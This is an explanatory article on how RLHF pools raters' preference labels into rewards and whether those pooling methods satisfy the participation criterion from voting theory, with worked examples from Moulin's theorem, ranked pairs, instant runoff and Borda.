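# The participation criterion and the pooling of raters' preference labels in RLHF

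## How many raters' labels become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. Developers use many thousands of these judgements to fit a model that scores answers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Raters often disagree, so their judgements have to be combined into one score for each answer.

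In voting theory, a rule satisfies the participation criterion if adding a voter who prefers A to B never changes the winner from A to B. Do the procedures that pool raters' labels in RLHF satisfy this criterion? If not, which ones can make a response lose when an honest rater who prefers it is added?

### From a prompt to a trained model

Training starts with a prompt, x. The current model writes two or more responses to it, and a rater labels one response, y, as better than another, z. Developers gather these labels over many prompts and then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each response a single number.

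The usual choice for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores to the chance of a preference:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most likely, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss:

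Loss(r) = sum over all labels of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))))

Each label adds one term to the training loss. The term is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the other response, and it grows as that gap shrinks or reverses.

Next comes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Developers train it to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, typically the same model before RLHF began. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

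maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β means that the reward counts for more and the penalty for less. (Many papers put β in front of the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.) If training reaches the exact optimum, the solution has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

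The response with the highest reward gains the most probability relative to what it had under the reference policy. It may still not be the most likely response, because the reference policy may rarely have produced it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels with the same logistic loss, and the same questions about pooling apply.

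### Where the raters' views meet

The loss does not depend on which rater gave each label. If five raters judge one pair of responses and split 3–2, the loss sums five terms. Three favor a higher score for the majority's choice relative to the other response, and two favor a lower one. If these are the only two responses, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 3/5, which means the majority's choice scores log(3/2), or about 0.41, higher than the other.

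Developers can also take a majority vote before they fit the reward model. They replace the 3–2 tally with one label for the majority's choice and drop the two dissenting labels, so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote look the same in the data.

Alternatively, they send each pair to only one rater. No two raters then judge the same pair, and their preferences are combined only when the scores are fitted. If one rater puts A above B and another puts B above C, the scores will put A above C, though nobody compared those two. Labels can still conflict. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of three labels on one prompt: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three different people may have supplied them, and each label is the only one on its pair. No set of scores can match all three, and the fit makes the rewards equal.

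Outsiders mostly don't know which of these methods the developers of the leading models use. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He adds that nobody outside knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. The evidence therefore comes from public datasets and published recipes, which may not be typical.

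One rater per pair looks like the default. Xiao and colleagues say it is, because a second rater on every comparison would double the cost. They point to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI project that did much to establish RLHF, where a rater saw four to nine responses to a prompt, which makes 6 to 36 pairs. (Xiao and colleagues also allow one rater's labels to form a cycle, though this can't happen if the rater puts the responses in a strict order.) *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one rater per prompt for both Anthropic's HH dataset, with 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, and PRISM, with 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four labels on every pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, but its experiments keep only one of the four for training, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

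Several raters per pair is more common where labels are expensive and the builders want to be sure of them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared long research reports, with at least three experts per pair, and a majority vote decided the single label that went into the dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which NVIDIA applied to more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five raters score each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero on the scale. The team averages the three scores that agree most and rounds the result to a whole number. Unlike a majority vote, this method can discard a pair on which raters split two to one. If two raters find the second response slightly better (+1 each) and one finds the first slightly better (−1), the average is one third, which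 rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues leave zeros out of reward training.

Halpern and colleagues go further and say that many prominent deployments deliberately reduce disagreement to majority labels. That is in tension with the claim that most pairs get only one rater. Both can be trivially true, because when a pair has one label, that label is the majority. But published work doesn't establish how often a developer has labels that split 3–2 and discards the two in the minority.

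Work that keeps the split among raters is rarer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) records the fraction of raters who preferred each response and trains ensembles of reward models on those fractions. *Cultivating Pluralism* introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which makes more such work possible because at least ten people judged the same responses on 2,582 of its prompts. Each person picked the best of four responses, which ranks that response above the other three but does not rank those three against each other.

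People who build preference datasets only occasionally treat the pooling of labels openly as an election. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), several people independently ranked the responses to a prompt, and the project merged their rankings with ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method sorts all pairs of responses by the size of the majority, then accepts those majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. OpenAI has also merged rankings from the public, but for other purposes. *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, averaged each response's position across raters to get a crowd ranking, and used it to check a set of scoring rubrics. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), rankings from about 1,000 people informed changes to the Model Spec, the company's written account of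 how its models should behave. Neither publication describes fitting a reward to those rankings.

### The voting rules in question

Suppose five raters each label every pair of three responses, A, B and C, exactly once. We call this condition equal labelling. Three raters rank A first, then B, then C, and the other two rank B first, then C, then A. The tally for each pair is the number of raters who preferred each response. A leads both B and C by 3–2, and B leads C by 5–0.

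| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda | Copeland | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. In this example, it is A. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists ranked pairs as one such rule.

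The Borda count adds up a response's tallies against all opponents. Most people know it as a system of points for each place on a ballot (with three responses, 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last). The textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the two forms give the same totals. B wins here by 7 to 6. No rater ranks B last, while two rank A last.

The Copeland rule scores each response by the number of opponents it beats, regardless of the size of each majority, and counts a tie as one half. A beats both of its opponents, so A wins.

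The same honest labels thus produce two different winners. This matters for RLHF because, when every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry fit to all fifteen labels ranks the responses as Borda does, while a fit to the majority-vote labels ranks them as Copeland does.

Instant runoff works on whole rankings. It eliminates the response with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to the next remaining response on each, and repeats until one response is left. In the five-rater example, it eliminates C, and A beats B by 3–2. But instant runoff can eliminate a Condorcet winner. If four raters rank A, C, B, three rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B, then a majority prefers C to A (5–4) and to B (6–3). C has only two first places, though, so it is eliminated first and A wins. Pairwise tallies aren't enough to run this rule because they don't determine how many raters put each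 response first.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner to find. Suppose that three raters hold these rankings:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. Borda gives each response 3 points and Copeland gives each 1, so both rules need a tie-break.

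### Why disagreement turns the fit into a vote

The Bradley–Terry model came into RLHF as a method of statistical estimation. On this reading, each response has a true quality, raters perceive it with some noise, and more labels give a more precise estimate. An extra rater is treated as an extra measurement, which can be wrong by chance, rather than as a person with an interest in the result.

Halpern and colleagues argue that this picture fails once raters want different things, because the fitted reward is then a compromise between them. If 100 raters comparing a single pair, A and B, all lean slightly towards A, each choosing it 60% of the time, the expected tally is 60–40. It is also 60–40 if 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. At that tally, the fitted lead for A is 0.41 in both cases. That number estimates how far each leaning rater favours A, but in the divided group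 it reflects only how many raters are on each side and doesn't describe any one rater's preference.

Policy training then uses this count. If the reference policy wrote A and B equally often, setting β to 1 gives A 60% of the probability. Setting β to 5 gives A 88% and leaves 12% for B, which 40 raters preferred.

With three or more responses, the fitted scores may not match every tally. Three responses have three tallies but only two independent gaps between scores, since the third gap follows from the other two. For the five raters above, the tallies of A against B and of A against C would each fit a lead of 0.41 for A, which would leave B and C level, but all five raters put B above C. No list of scores matches all three tallies, so the fit is a compromise, and in this example it scores B highest even though a majority prefers A to B. In a real reward model, a label on one prompt can also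 shift the scores on another, because the model is a neural network with shared parameters.

Whether a rater has standing to object to how labels are pooled depends on what the developers wanted from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and given that aim, a dissenting label is mostly an error. Anthropic's 2022 team largely let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating raters as a source of evidence. The idea that a rater has a vote fits best with the authority model, in which a label counts because of who gave it. The loss function is the same in every case, though, so even a developer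 who thinks of raters as measuring instruments is in effect counting votes when raters disagree.

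## The participation criterion and the voting rules that fail it

Suppose a rule picks one winner from any set of ballots, and then one more voter, i, arrives and votes honestly. Write f(P) for the winner from the ballots P, and f(P + i) for the winner once i has voted. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, define participation as the requirement that

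voter i likes f(P + i) at least as much as f(P), for every P and every ranking that i might hold.

Because the requirement covers every possible set of ballots, one counterexample is enough for a rule to fail, and a rule that fails may still serve nearly all its voters well. (How often the failure turns up in real elections is a separate matter.)

The criterion also has a version for groups. In *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, Mohsin (2026) counts a voting rule as failing this version if A wins when a group votes, B wins when the whole group stays away, and every member prefers B to A. The members' rankings may otherwise differ.

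If the joining voters all have the same ranking, the group version of the criterion follows from the single-voter version. When they join one at a time and no arrival makes the result worse by their shared ranking, all the arrivals together can't make it worse either. This argument fails when their rankings differ. For example, one voter might rank C, B, A and another B, A, C. The first voter's arrival might change the winner from B to C, and the second's might then change it from C to A. Each voter prefers the change they cause, but both prefer B, which would have won without them, to A.

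### Why adding up points is safe

Under many voting rules, each ballot assigns points to every alternative, never giving an alternative fewer points than one the voter ranks below it, and the alternative with the highest total wins. These rules include the Borda count and plurality, the ordinary one-choice ballot, which gives 1 point to the voter's first choice and 0 to the rest. Suppose a fixed ordering of the alternatives settles any ties.

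Let S(A) and S(B) be the totals before the new voter arrives, and let a and b be the points that the voter gives to A and B. If A wins at first, then S(A) ≥ S(B). If B wins afterwards, then S(B) + b ≥ S(A) + a. Rearranging gives

b − a ≥ S(A) − S(B) ≥ 0

so the voter gave B at least as many points as A. Someone who prefers A to B does not do that under Borda, where a higher place always earns more. Under plurality the voter might give both of them zero. But then A and B must have been level before the vote and still be level after it, and the list that favored A the first time favors A again. So B can't take the win from A.

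The same proof works for a group if a and b stand for the group's combined points, so points rules never fail Mohsin's version either. The proof relies on the fact that the points on a ballot don't depend on anyone else's ballot and that the rule adds them up. A rule that compares median ratings instead of totals can fail participation.

### How instant runoff fails

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described the no-show paradox in 1983. They found it in the single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one seat to fill. An election with three candidates, called Top, Center and Bottom, can produce it.

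At first there are 94 voters. Of these, 25 rank Top first and Center second. Another 30 rank Center first, and half of them rank Top second while the other half rank Bottom second. The remaining 39 rank Bottom first. Then six more people vote, all ranking Top first, Center second and Bottom last.

| Candidate | 94 voters, first count | 94 voters, second count | 100 voters, first count | 100 voters, second count |
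|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25 | – | 31 | 46 |
| Center | 30 | 55 | 30 | – |
| Bottom | 39 | 39 | 39 | 54 |

If the six voters stay home, Top is eliminated, its 25 ballots transfer to Center, and Center beats Bottom 55–39. If they vote, Top has one more first-place vote than Center, so Center is eliminated instead. Center's ballots split evenly between Top and Bottom, and Bottom wins 54–46. By voting, the six changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

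When these six join, Center's head-to-head lead over Bottom grows from 55–39 to 61–39. But instant runoff counts only the top remaining name on each ballot, so while Top is still in the race, it does not count their preference for Center over Bottom.

### Criteria that are easy to confuse with participation

Voting theorists have several other criteria about what extra support should do. They differ in what happens to the ballots.

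| Criterion | What happens to the ballots | What the rule must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A voter joins who prefers A to B | The winner does not change from A to B |
| Positive involvement | A voter joins who ranks the winner, A, first | A still wins |
| Negative involvement | A voter joins who ranks a losing alternative last | It still loses |
| Monotonicity | An existing voter moves the winner, A, up a ballot and leaves the rest in order | A still wins |
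| Consistency | Two separate groups that both elect A merge | A still wins |
| Strategyproofness | An existing voter swaps an honest ballot for a dishonest one | That voter does not get a better result |

For a rule with a single winner, participation implies both positive and negative involvement. If the new voter ranks the current winner first, any change of winner is worse for that voter, so participation forbids it. If the new voter ranks a losing alternative last, a win for that alternative would be the worst possible result for that voter, so participation forbids that too.

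A rule can satisfy positive involvement and still fail participation, as instant runoff does. If a new voter ranks the winner first, the winner gains one vote in every round and no other candidate's count changes, so the rule eliminates the same candidates in the same order and the winner still wins. The six voters above made their second choice lose, which positive involvement doesn't rule out because it protects only a voter's first choice.

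Maximin, or minimax, also satisfies positive involvement but fails participation. It elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If A is winning and a voter who ranks A first joins, A's margin against every opponent improves by one vote. No other alternative's worst margin can improve by more than that, so A still wins. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, lists maximin among the rules that satisfy positive involvement. An example below shows that maximin fails participation with four alternatives.

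Monotonicity concerns a fixed set of voters. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) groups it with the criteria on how a rule responds to growing support. The Copeland rule satisfies monotonicity, because moving A up a ballot can only help A in its own head-to-head votes, but it fails participation.

Participation doesn't guarantee monotonicity either. Under an odd points rule, the ballot C, A, B could give 3 points to C, 2 to A and none to B, while the ballot A, C, B gives 1 point to A and half a point to C. Voters always give more points to the candidates they prefer, so the points proof applies and the rule satisfies participation. But a voter who moves A from second place to first takes a point away from A, which could make A lose the election.

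Consistency, often called reinforcement, is closer to participation. If an election with only one voter goes to that voter's first choice, then consistency implies positive involvement. When the existing electorate elects A and a new voter's first choice is A, the combined electorate must also elect A. But *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (Moulin, 1988) gives rules that satisfy participation but not consistency, and others that satisfy consistency but not participation. Points rules satisfy both. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) recounts a related theorem by Peyton Young. Among rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and in which a large enough majority always prevails over a small group, only the points rules are consistent.

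All Condorcet-consistent rules fail consistency, even with three alternatives. In one example, six voters split evenly among the three rankings of the Condorcet cycle: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By symmetry, we can assume the rule picks A. Three other voters, two ranking A, C, B and one ranking C, A, B, have A as their Condorcet winner, so the rule picks A for them too. In the combined group, C beats both A and B by 5–4, so the rule must pick C even though it picked A for each group separately. Brandt, Dong and Peters reduced the number of voters from nine to eight and showed that no smaller number is enough.

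Strategyproofness is much harder to satisfy than participation. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule under which three or more alternatives can win is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Borda satisfies participation but is easy to manipulate. In the previous section's example, three raters ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A, and Borda chose B by 7 points to 6. If one of the three moves B to last place, A and B tie at 6. If a second does the same, A wins by 6 to 5. So under Borda, voting honestly never gives a voter a worse result than abstaining, but voting dishonestly may give a better result than voting honestly.

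*Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) concerns voters who gain by reversing their whole ranking, a form of dishonesty closely tied to abstention. Suppose a voter would gain by abstaining. Now duplicate every voter, and let one of this voter's two copies reverse their ballot. Under any rule that depends only on head-to-head margins, the two copies' ballots cancel. This leaves a doubled version of the election in which the voter abstained, which has the same winner under most rules, so the reversal helps the voter too. This explains why, when the number of voters is even, Condorcet-consistent rules must reward reversal starting at 24 voters, exactly double the 12 at which they must reward abstention.

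### Moulin's theorem

Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives and at least 25 potential voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule with a single winner satisfies participation. The theorem covers every such rule, including ones that nobody has invented yet. (Some rules that choose by lottery escape it.)

Ranked pairs, the method with which the OpenAssistant project merged its contributors' rankings, is one of the rules it covers. Start with 22 voters:

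- 8 rank A, D, B, C
- 7 rank B, C, A, D
- 7 rank C, D, B, A

The largest majorities are A over D, D over B and B over C, each by 15–7. Ranked pairs accepts all three, which puts A at the top. Every other majority is 14–8 and either conflicts with these three or follows from them.

Now two more people vote, both with the ranking A, B, C, D. They raise C's majority over D from 14–8 to 16–8, which is now larger than D's 15–9 majority over B, so the rule accepts C over D first. It then skips D over B, which would complete a cycle because the rule has already accepted B over C. Only D's win over B had kept B below A, so the rule then accepts B's 14–10 majority over A, and B wins. Both new voters ranked A first, so the rule fails positive involvement as well as participation. Nothing published indicates that such a failure occurred in OpenAssistant's data.

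A designer could choose maximin instead and keep positive involvement, but maximin can elect a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other one head to head. Holliday proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy positive involvement, never elect a Condorcet loser, and also let one extra voter break any tie in favor of any of the tied alternatives. If voters may rank alternatives as equal, then every Condorcet-consistent rule for four or more alternatives sometimes makes an alternative lose because of a ballot that puts it in first place, according to *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes*. Maximin therefore guarantees positive involvement only for voters who rank A alone in first place.

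### Why no Condorcet-consistent rule escapes

The main step of the proof is a short argument that Holliday traces to Moulin and to Joaquín Pérez. If C beats A by a larger margin than any candidate beats C, then a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation can't elect A.

Suppose A wins. Add voters who rank A first and C second, just enough of them to turn C's worst defeat into a win. By the participation criterion, A must still win. But C still beats A, because its lead was larger than the number of voters added, and C now beats everyone else too. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect C. It can't elect both A and C, so A did not win the original election.

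*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* applies this to an electorate of ten:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |

Swapping A with D and B with C on every ballot only reorders the table's rows. Ruling out A and B as winners is therefore enough, because the same argument with the letters swapped rules out C and D.

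So suppose that A or B wins, and add two voters who rank A, B, C, D. By participation, the winner is still A or B. Among these twelve voters, C beats A by 8–4 and loses to B and D by 7–5. Adding three voters who rank A, C, B, D would make C the Condorcet winner, by 8–7 over each opponent. This rules out A, because participation would require A to keep winning when voters who rank A first join. Among the same twelve voters, A beats B by 9–3 and D by 7–5. Adding five voters who rank B, A, C, D to the twelve would make A the Condorcet winner, by 9–8 over B and C and 12–5 over D. This likewise rules out B, so no possible winner is left.

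This version needs as many as 17 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters reach the contradiction with 12 by also letting voters leave. If a voter ranks the winner last, participation implies that the same candidate still wins after that voter leaves. If a different candidate won, the voter's return would elect the candidate they rank last.

Suppose A won with the original twelve voters. The three who ranked the candidates B, D, C, A put A last, so two of them can leave and A still wins. If a voter with the ranking A, C, D, B then joins, C becomes the Condorcet winner, beating each opponent 6–5.

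If B won instead, one voter with the ranking D, C, A, B can leave, and B still wins. Two voters with the ranking C, A, B, D then leave, so nine remain. The winner must now be B or D, because a win for A or C would mean that those two voters' votes had hurt them.

- If B is the winner, add two voters with B, A, C, D. A is now the Condorcet winner, by 6–5 over B and C and 7–4 over D. (The published text adds only one such voter, which leaves A and C level.)
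- If D is the winner, remove one voter with A, B, C, D and add three with D, C, B, A. B is now the Condorcet winner, by 6–5 over A and C and 7–4 over D.

Either way, the rule violates one of the two criteria. The result extends to more than four alternatives by adding new ones at the bottom of every ballot. A rule that satisfied both criteria could never elect these new alternatives. With only one voter, it would elect that voter's first choice, and adding another voter could not change the winner to an alternative that the added voter ranks at the bottom.

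Brandt, Geist and Peters found this proof by computer. They turned the two criteria into a huge logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a formula true or proves that there is none. With four alternatives there are 24 possible rankings, so n people can vote in 24ⁿ ways, which is far too many to list. The researchers therefore searched first among rules that use only head-to-head margins. They then checked a wider class of rules, using only the rankings that appeared in the resulting proof. For up to 11 voters, the solver found a rule that satisfies both criteria, as a table with 1,204,215 entries. In 99.8% of the entries, the rule picks a maximin winner.

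The paper gives exact limits for several kinds of rule with four alternatives:

| Kind of rule | Participation is possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule with one winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Any rule that always picks a maximin winner | 6 | 7 |
| Any rule that always picks a Kemeny winner | 3 | 4 |
| Condorcet-consistent rules that may return a tie, where voters judge the tie by its best member | 16 | 17 |
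| The same, where voters judge the tie by its worst member | 13 | 14 |

Kemeny's rule elects the top alternative in the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots. Familiar rules fail participation with far fewer voters than the general limit. The result that participation can hold for up to 11 voters relies on a look-up table that would be impractical to write by hand.

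Every Condorcet-consistent rule must also fail participation somewhere between 8,000 and 12,000 voters, because each step of the 12-voter proof still works when every voter is replaced with 1,000 identical ones. The proof does not show that such failures are common.

### Three alternatives, or a single scale

With three alternatives, Moulin found that Condorcet-consistency and participation can go together. Maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies both, and one can check this by hand. Take a new voter who prefers A to B, and look at the worst margin of each:

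- If the voter ranks C first, both of B's margins fall by one vote. A's worst margin falls by at most one.
- If C is in the middle, both of A's margins rise and both of B's fall.
- If C is last, both of A's margins rise by one. B's worst margin rises by at most one.

B never gains on A, so B can't take the win from it.

This no longer holds with a fourth alternative, because two alternatives can now have their worst defeats against different opponents, and one ballot can deepen one defeat while easing the other. Removing one voter from each row of the ten-voter table leaves six voters, and B and C tie under maximin, since B's worst defeat is 4–2 against A and C's is 4–2 against D. Suppose the tie-break picks B, and a seventh voter then arrives with the ranking A, B, C, D. B's defeat by A deepens to 5–2, C's defeat by D shrinks to 4–3, and C wins, although the new voter preferred B. If the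 tie-break had picked C instead, adding a voter with the ranking D, C, B, A would have made B win, although that voter preferred C.

Brandt and colleagues (2024) show that, with three alternatives, a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation must always choose from among the maximin winners, provided that doubling every ballot never changes the rule's result. This still allows ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule and several other well-known methods, which all pick the same winners as maximin when there are three alternatives. With a fixed order for breaking ties, these methods satisfy participation.

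Copeland's rule does not use the sizes of the majorities, so it gives a three-way tie when three alternatives form a cycle. A fixed tie-break may then choose an alternative that maximin would reject.

Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the lowest Borda score, also fails the participation criterion with three alternatives. Suppose two voters rank A, C, B, two rank B, A, C, and two rank C, B, A. All three alternatives tie, and the tie-break picks C. If a seventh voter joins with the ranking C, A, B, then B has the lowest score and is eliminated, and A beats C by 4–3. By voting, the seventh voter has changed the winner from their first choice to their second.

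Condorcet-consistent rules also satisfy participation with any number of alternatives if people's views fit on a single scale, such as left to right, and voters prefer alternatives nearer to their own position. There is then always at least one alternative that no other beats. Mohsin gives a short proof. Suppose A wins because no other alternative beats it, and then some voters who prefer B to A stay away. Now A beats B outright, so B can't be the new winner. Even when views don't fit on a single scale, a voter can't get a better result from a Condorcet-consistent rule by staying away if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without that voter.

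Instant runoff has no such protection. The Top, Center and Bottom election fits on a single scale if Bottom's supporters all prefer Center to Top, and the six voters who hurt themselves by voting were at one end of it. Mohsin finds the same pattern in simulated instant-runoff elections, where the voters who would do better to stay home are mostly at the extremes. The risk grows with the number of alternatives.

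## What the criterion means when the voters are raters

In an election, voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, the count produces one winner, and a voter who stays home leaves everything else as it was. RLHF differs on each point. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, draw these contrasts:

| | Election | Preference modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | All possible prompts and responses, of which raters see a sample |
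| Input | Often a full ranking from every voter | Comparisons of a few pairs from each rater |
| Output | One winner, or a short list | A score for any response, including ones that nobody has rated |
| Standard of success | Voting criteria, or benefit to the voters | Accuracy on new prompts and responses |

They conclude that a voting criterion for reward models must apply to scores rather than to a single winner, and must distinguish the responses and raters in the training data from all others. Some voting criteria, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie, have no clear counterpart for reward models. Participation has one, but its meaning depends on what counts as a ballot, an absence and a result.

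A rater's ballot may be a full ranking of the responses to a prompt, or labels on a few pairs. It may also contain only labels on other prompts, since these can still shift the scores of the responses to this one. A ballot is honest if every label on it matches the rater's preference. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C, but sees only B and C. An honest label helps B and may lift it above A. A strict version of participation would rule out that reversal, while a narrower one would apply only to the pairs the rater labelled.

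A rater's absence is also less simple than a voter's. A developer who has budgeted for a fixed number of labels will replace a missing rater, so the alternative to one person's labels may be another person's. And if developers collect labels in rounds, an extra rater can change the model that writes the next batch of responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes this difference from elections. A clean test of participation therefore has to hold the responses, the other labels and the training procedure fixed.

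### A test for each kind of result

Suppose an honest rater who prefers response y to response z joins. Participation could rule out any of these changes:

| Result | What must not happen |
|---|---|
| Top response | It changes from y to z |
| Order of a pair | y scored above z, and now z scores above y |
| Reward gap | r(x, y) − r(x, z) shrinks |
| Policy | The rater likes the new policy less than the old one |

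A rule that passes the gap test also passes the order test, because a positive gap that never shrinks stays positive. A rule that passes the order test also passes the top-response test, because z can't replace y at the top without overtaking it. Neither implication works in reverse.

For example, plurality passes the top-response test. To get a full ranking from it, one can put the plurality winner first, remove it from every ballot and repeat. Suppose five raters rank A, B, C, four rank C, B, A, and four rank B, C, A. A has the most first places, and B beats C for second. Two more raters then join with the ranking C, A, B. C now comes first with six first places, and B beats A by 8–7 for second. The new raters moved their favorite to the top, but they also moved B above A, although they prefer A to B. This matters if developers train a reward model on the whole ranking.

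The policy test is harder to state because a policy is a set of probabilities, and a rater's view of it can depend on how strongly they prefer some responses to others. A rater is certainly no worse off if, for every k, the chance of getting one of their k favorite responses doesn't fall. A rule that passes the gap test on all of a rater's pairs guarantees this if training reaches the exact optimum described earlier. The ratio of two responses' probabilities increases with the reward gap between them, so a response can't become less likely relative to one the rater likes less, and probability can only shift toward responses the rater ranks higher.

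A rule can fail the gap test and still leave the rater better off. Take a simple rule that sets each reward to the average number of Borda points per rater, with β = 1 and a reference policy that makes all responses equally likely. Four raters rank A, B, C. A fifth then joins:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four raters | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Fifth rater ranks A, C, B | 68.2% | 20.5% | 11.3% |
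| Fifth rater ranks B, A, C | 58.3% | 32.0% | 9.6% |

In the second row, the new rater prefers A to C, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.8. The policy still improves for this rater, because A becomes more likely and B, their last choice, becomes less likely.

The new rater in the third row may be worse off for taking part. B, their favorite, gains, but so does C, their last choice. If they value B at 100, A at 95 and C at 0, their participation lowers the policy's expected value to them from 87.7 to 87.4. Borda still passes the order test, because it never reverses a pair against the new rater. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model can have a desirable property that the resulting policy lacks.

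*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar split for single labels. It proves, under mild assumptions, that adding a label for y over z with a very small weight never shrinks the fitted gap between their scores. The result covers DPO and many related methods. But y's own score can fall, as long as z's falls at least as far. In experiments with six Llama models, a training step sometimes lowered the score of the response the rater had chosen. Suppose y and z each start with a probability of 30%, and training lowers y to 20% and z to 10%. The odds of y over z have doubled, but a rater whose favorite is y now gets it less often.

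### Instant runoff needs whole rankings

Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only pairwise preferences. Instant runoff can't work from these, as two groups of five raters show:

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 |

In both groups, B beats A, A beats C and B beats C, each by 3–2. In group 1, B has the fewest first places, so instant runoff eliminates B, and A wins by beating C. In group 2, A has the fewest, so instant runoff eliminates A, and B wins by beating C. A method that uses only head-to-head tallies must give both groups the same result, so it can't be instant runoff. Tuynman and Mathieu (2026) publish another such pair of electorates in *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*.

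Instant runoff's no-show paradox therefore carries over to RLHF only if developers keep each rater's whole ranking and eliminate responses in rounds. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose a method that would allow this. A jury of raters would rank the responses to each prompt, a voting rule would merge the rankings, and the merged ranking would train the reward model. They leave the choice of rule open, but instant runoff is one of three that they illustrate, with these 23 voters:

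- 4 rank A, B, C
- 4 rank A, C, B
- 9 rank B, C, A
- 4 rank C, A, B
- 2 rank C, B, A

C has the fewest first places, six, so instant runoff eliminates it, and A beats B by 12–11. Three more raters then join, each ranking C first, A second and B last. C now has nine first places, so instant runoff eliminates A, which has eight. B and C tie at 13, and if the tie-break favors B, the new raters have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

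Other work on language models uses instant runoff for different purposes. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to ranked answers sampled from a model, so the "voters" are outputs with no stake in the result. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses it as one of its rules for merging complete rankings of models, for evaluation rather than reward training.

### Harm that is not a no-show paradox

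Adding raters can make a result worse for many people without violating the participation criterion, which protects only the raters who join. Suppose three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. If two more raters who prefer B join, B wins 4–3. This is worse for the three who prefer A, but the two who joined got the result they wanted.

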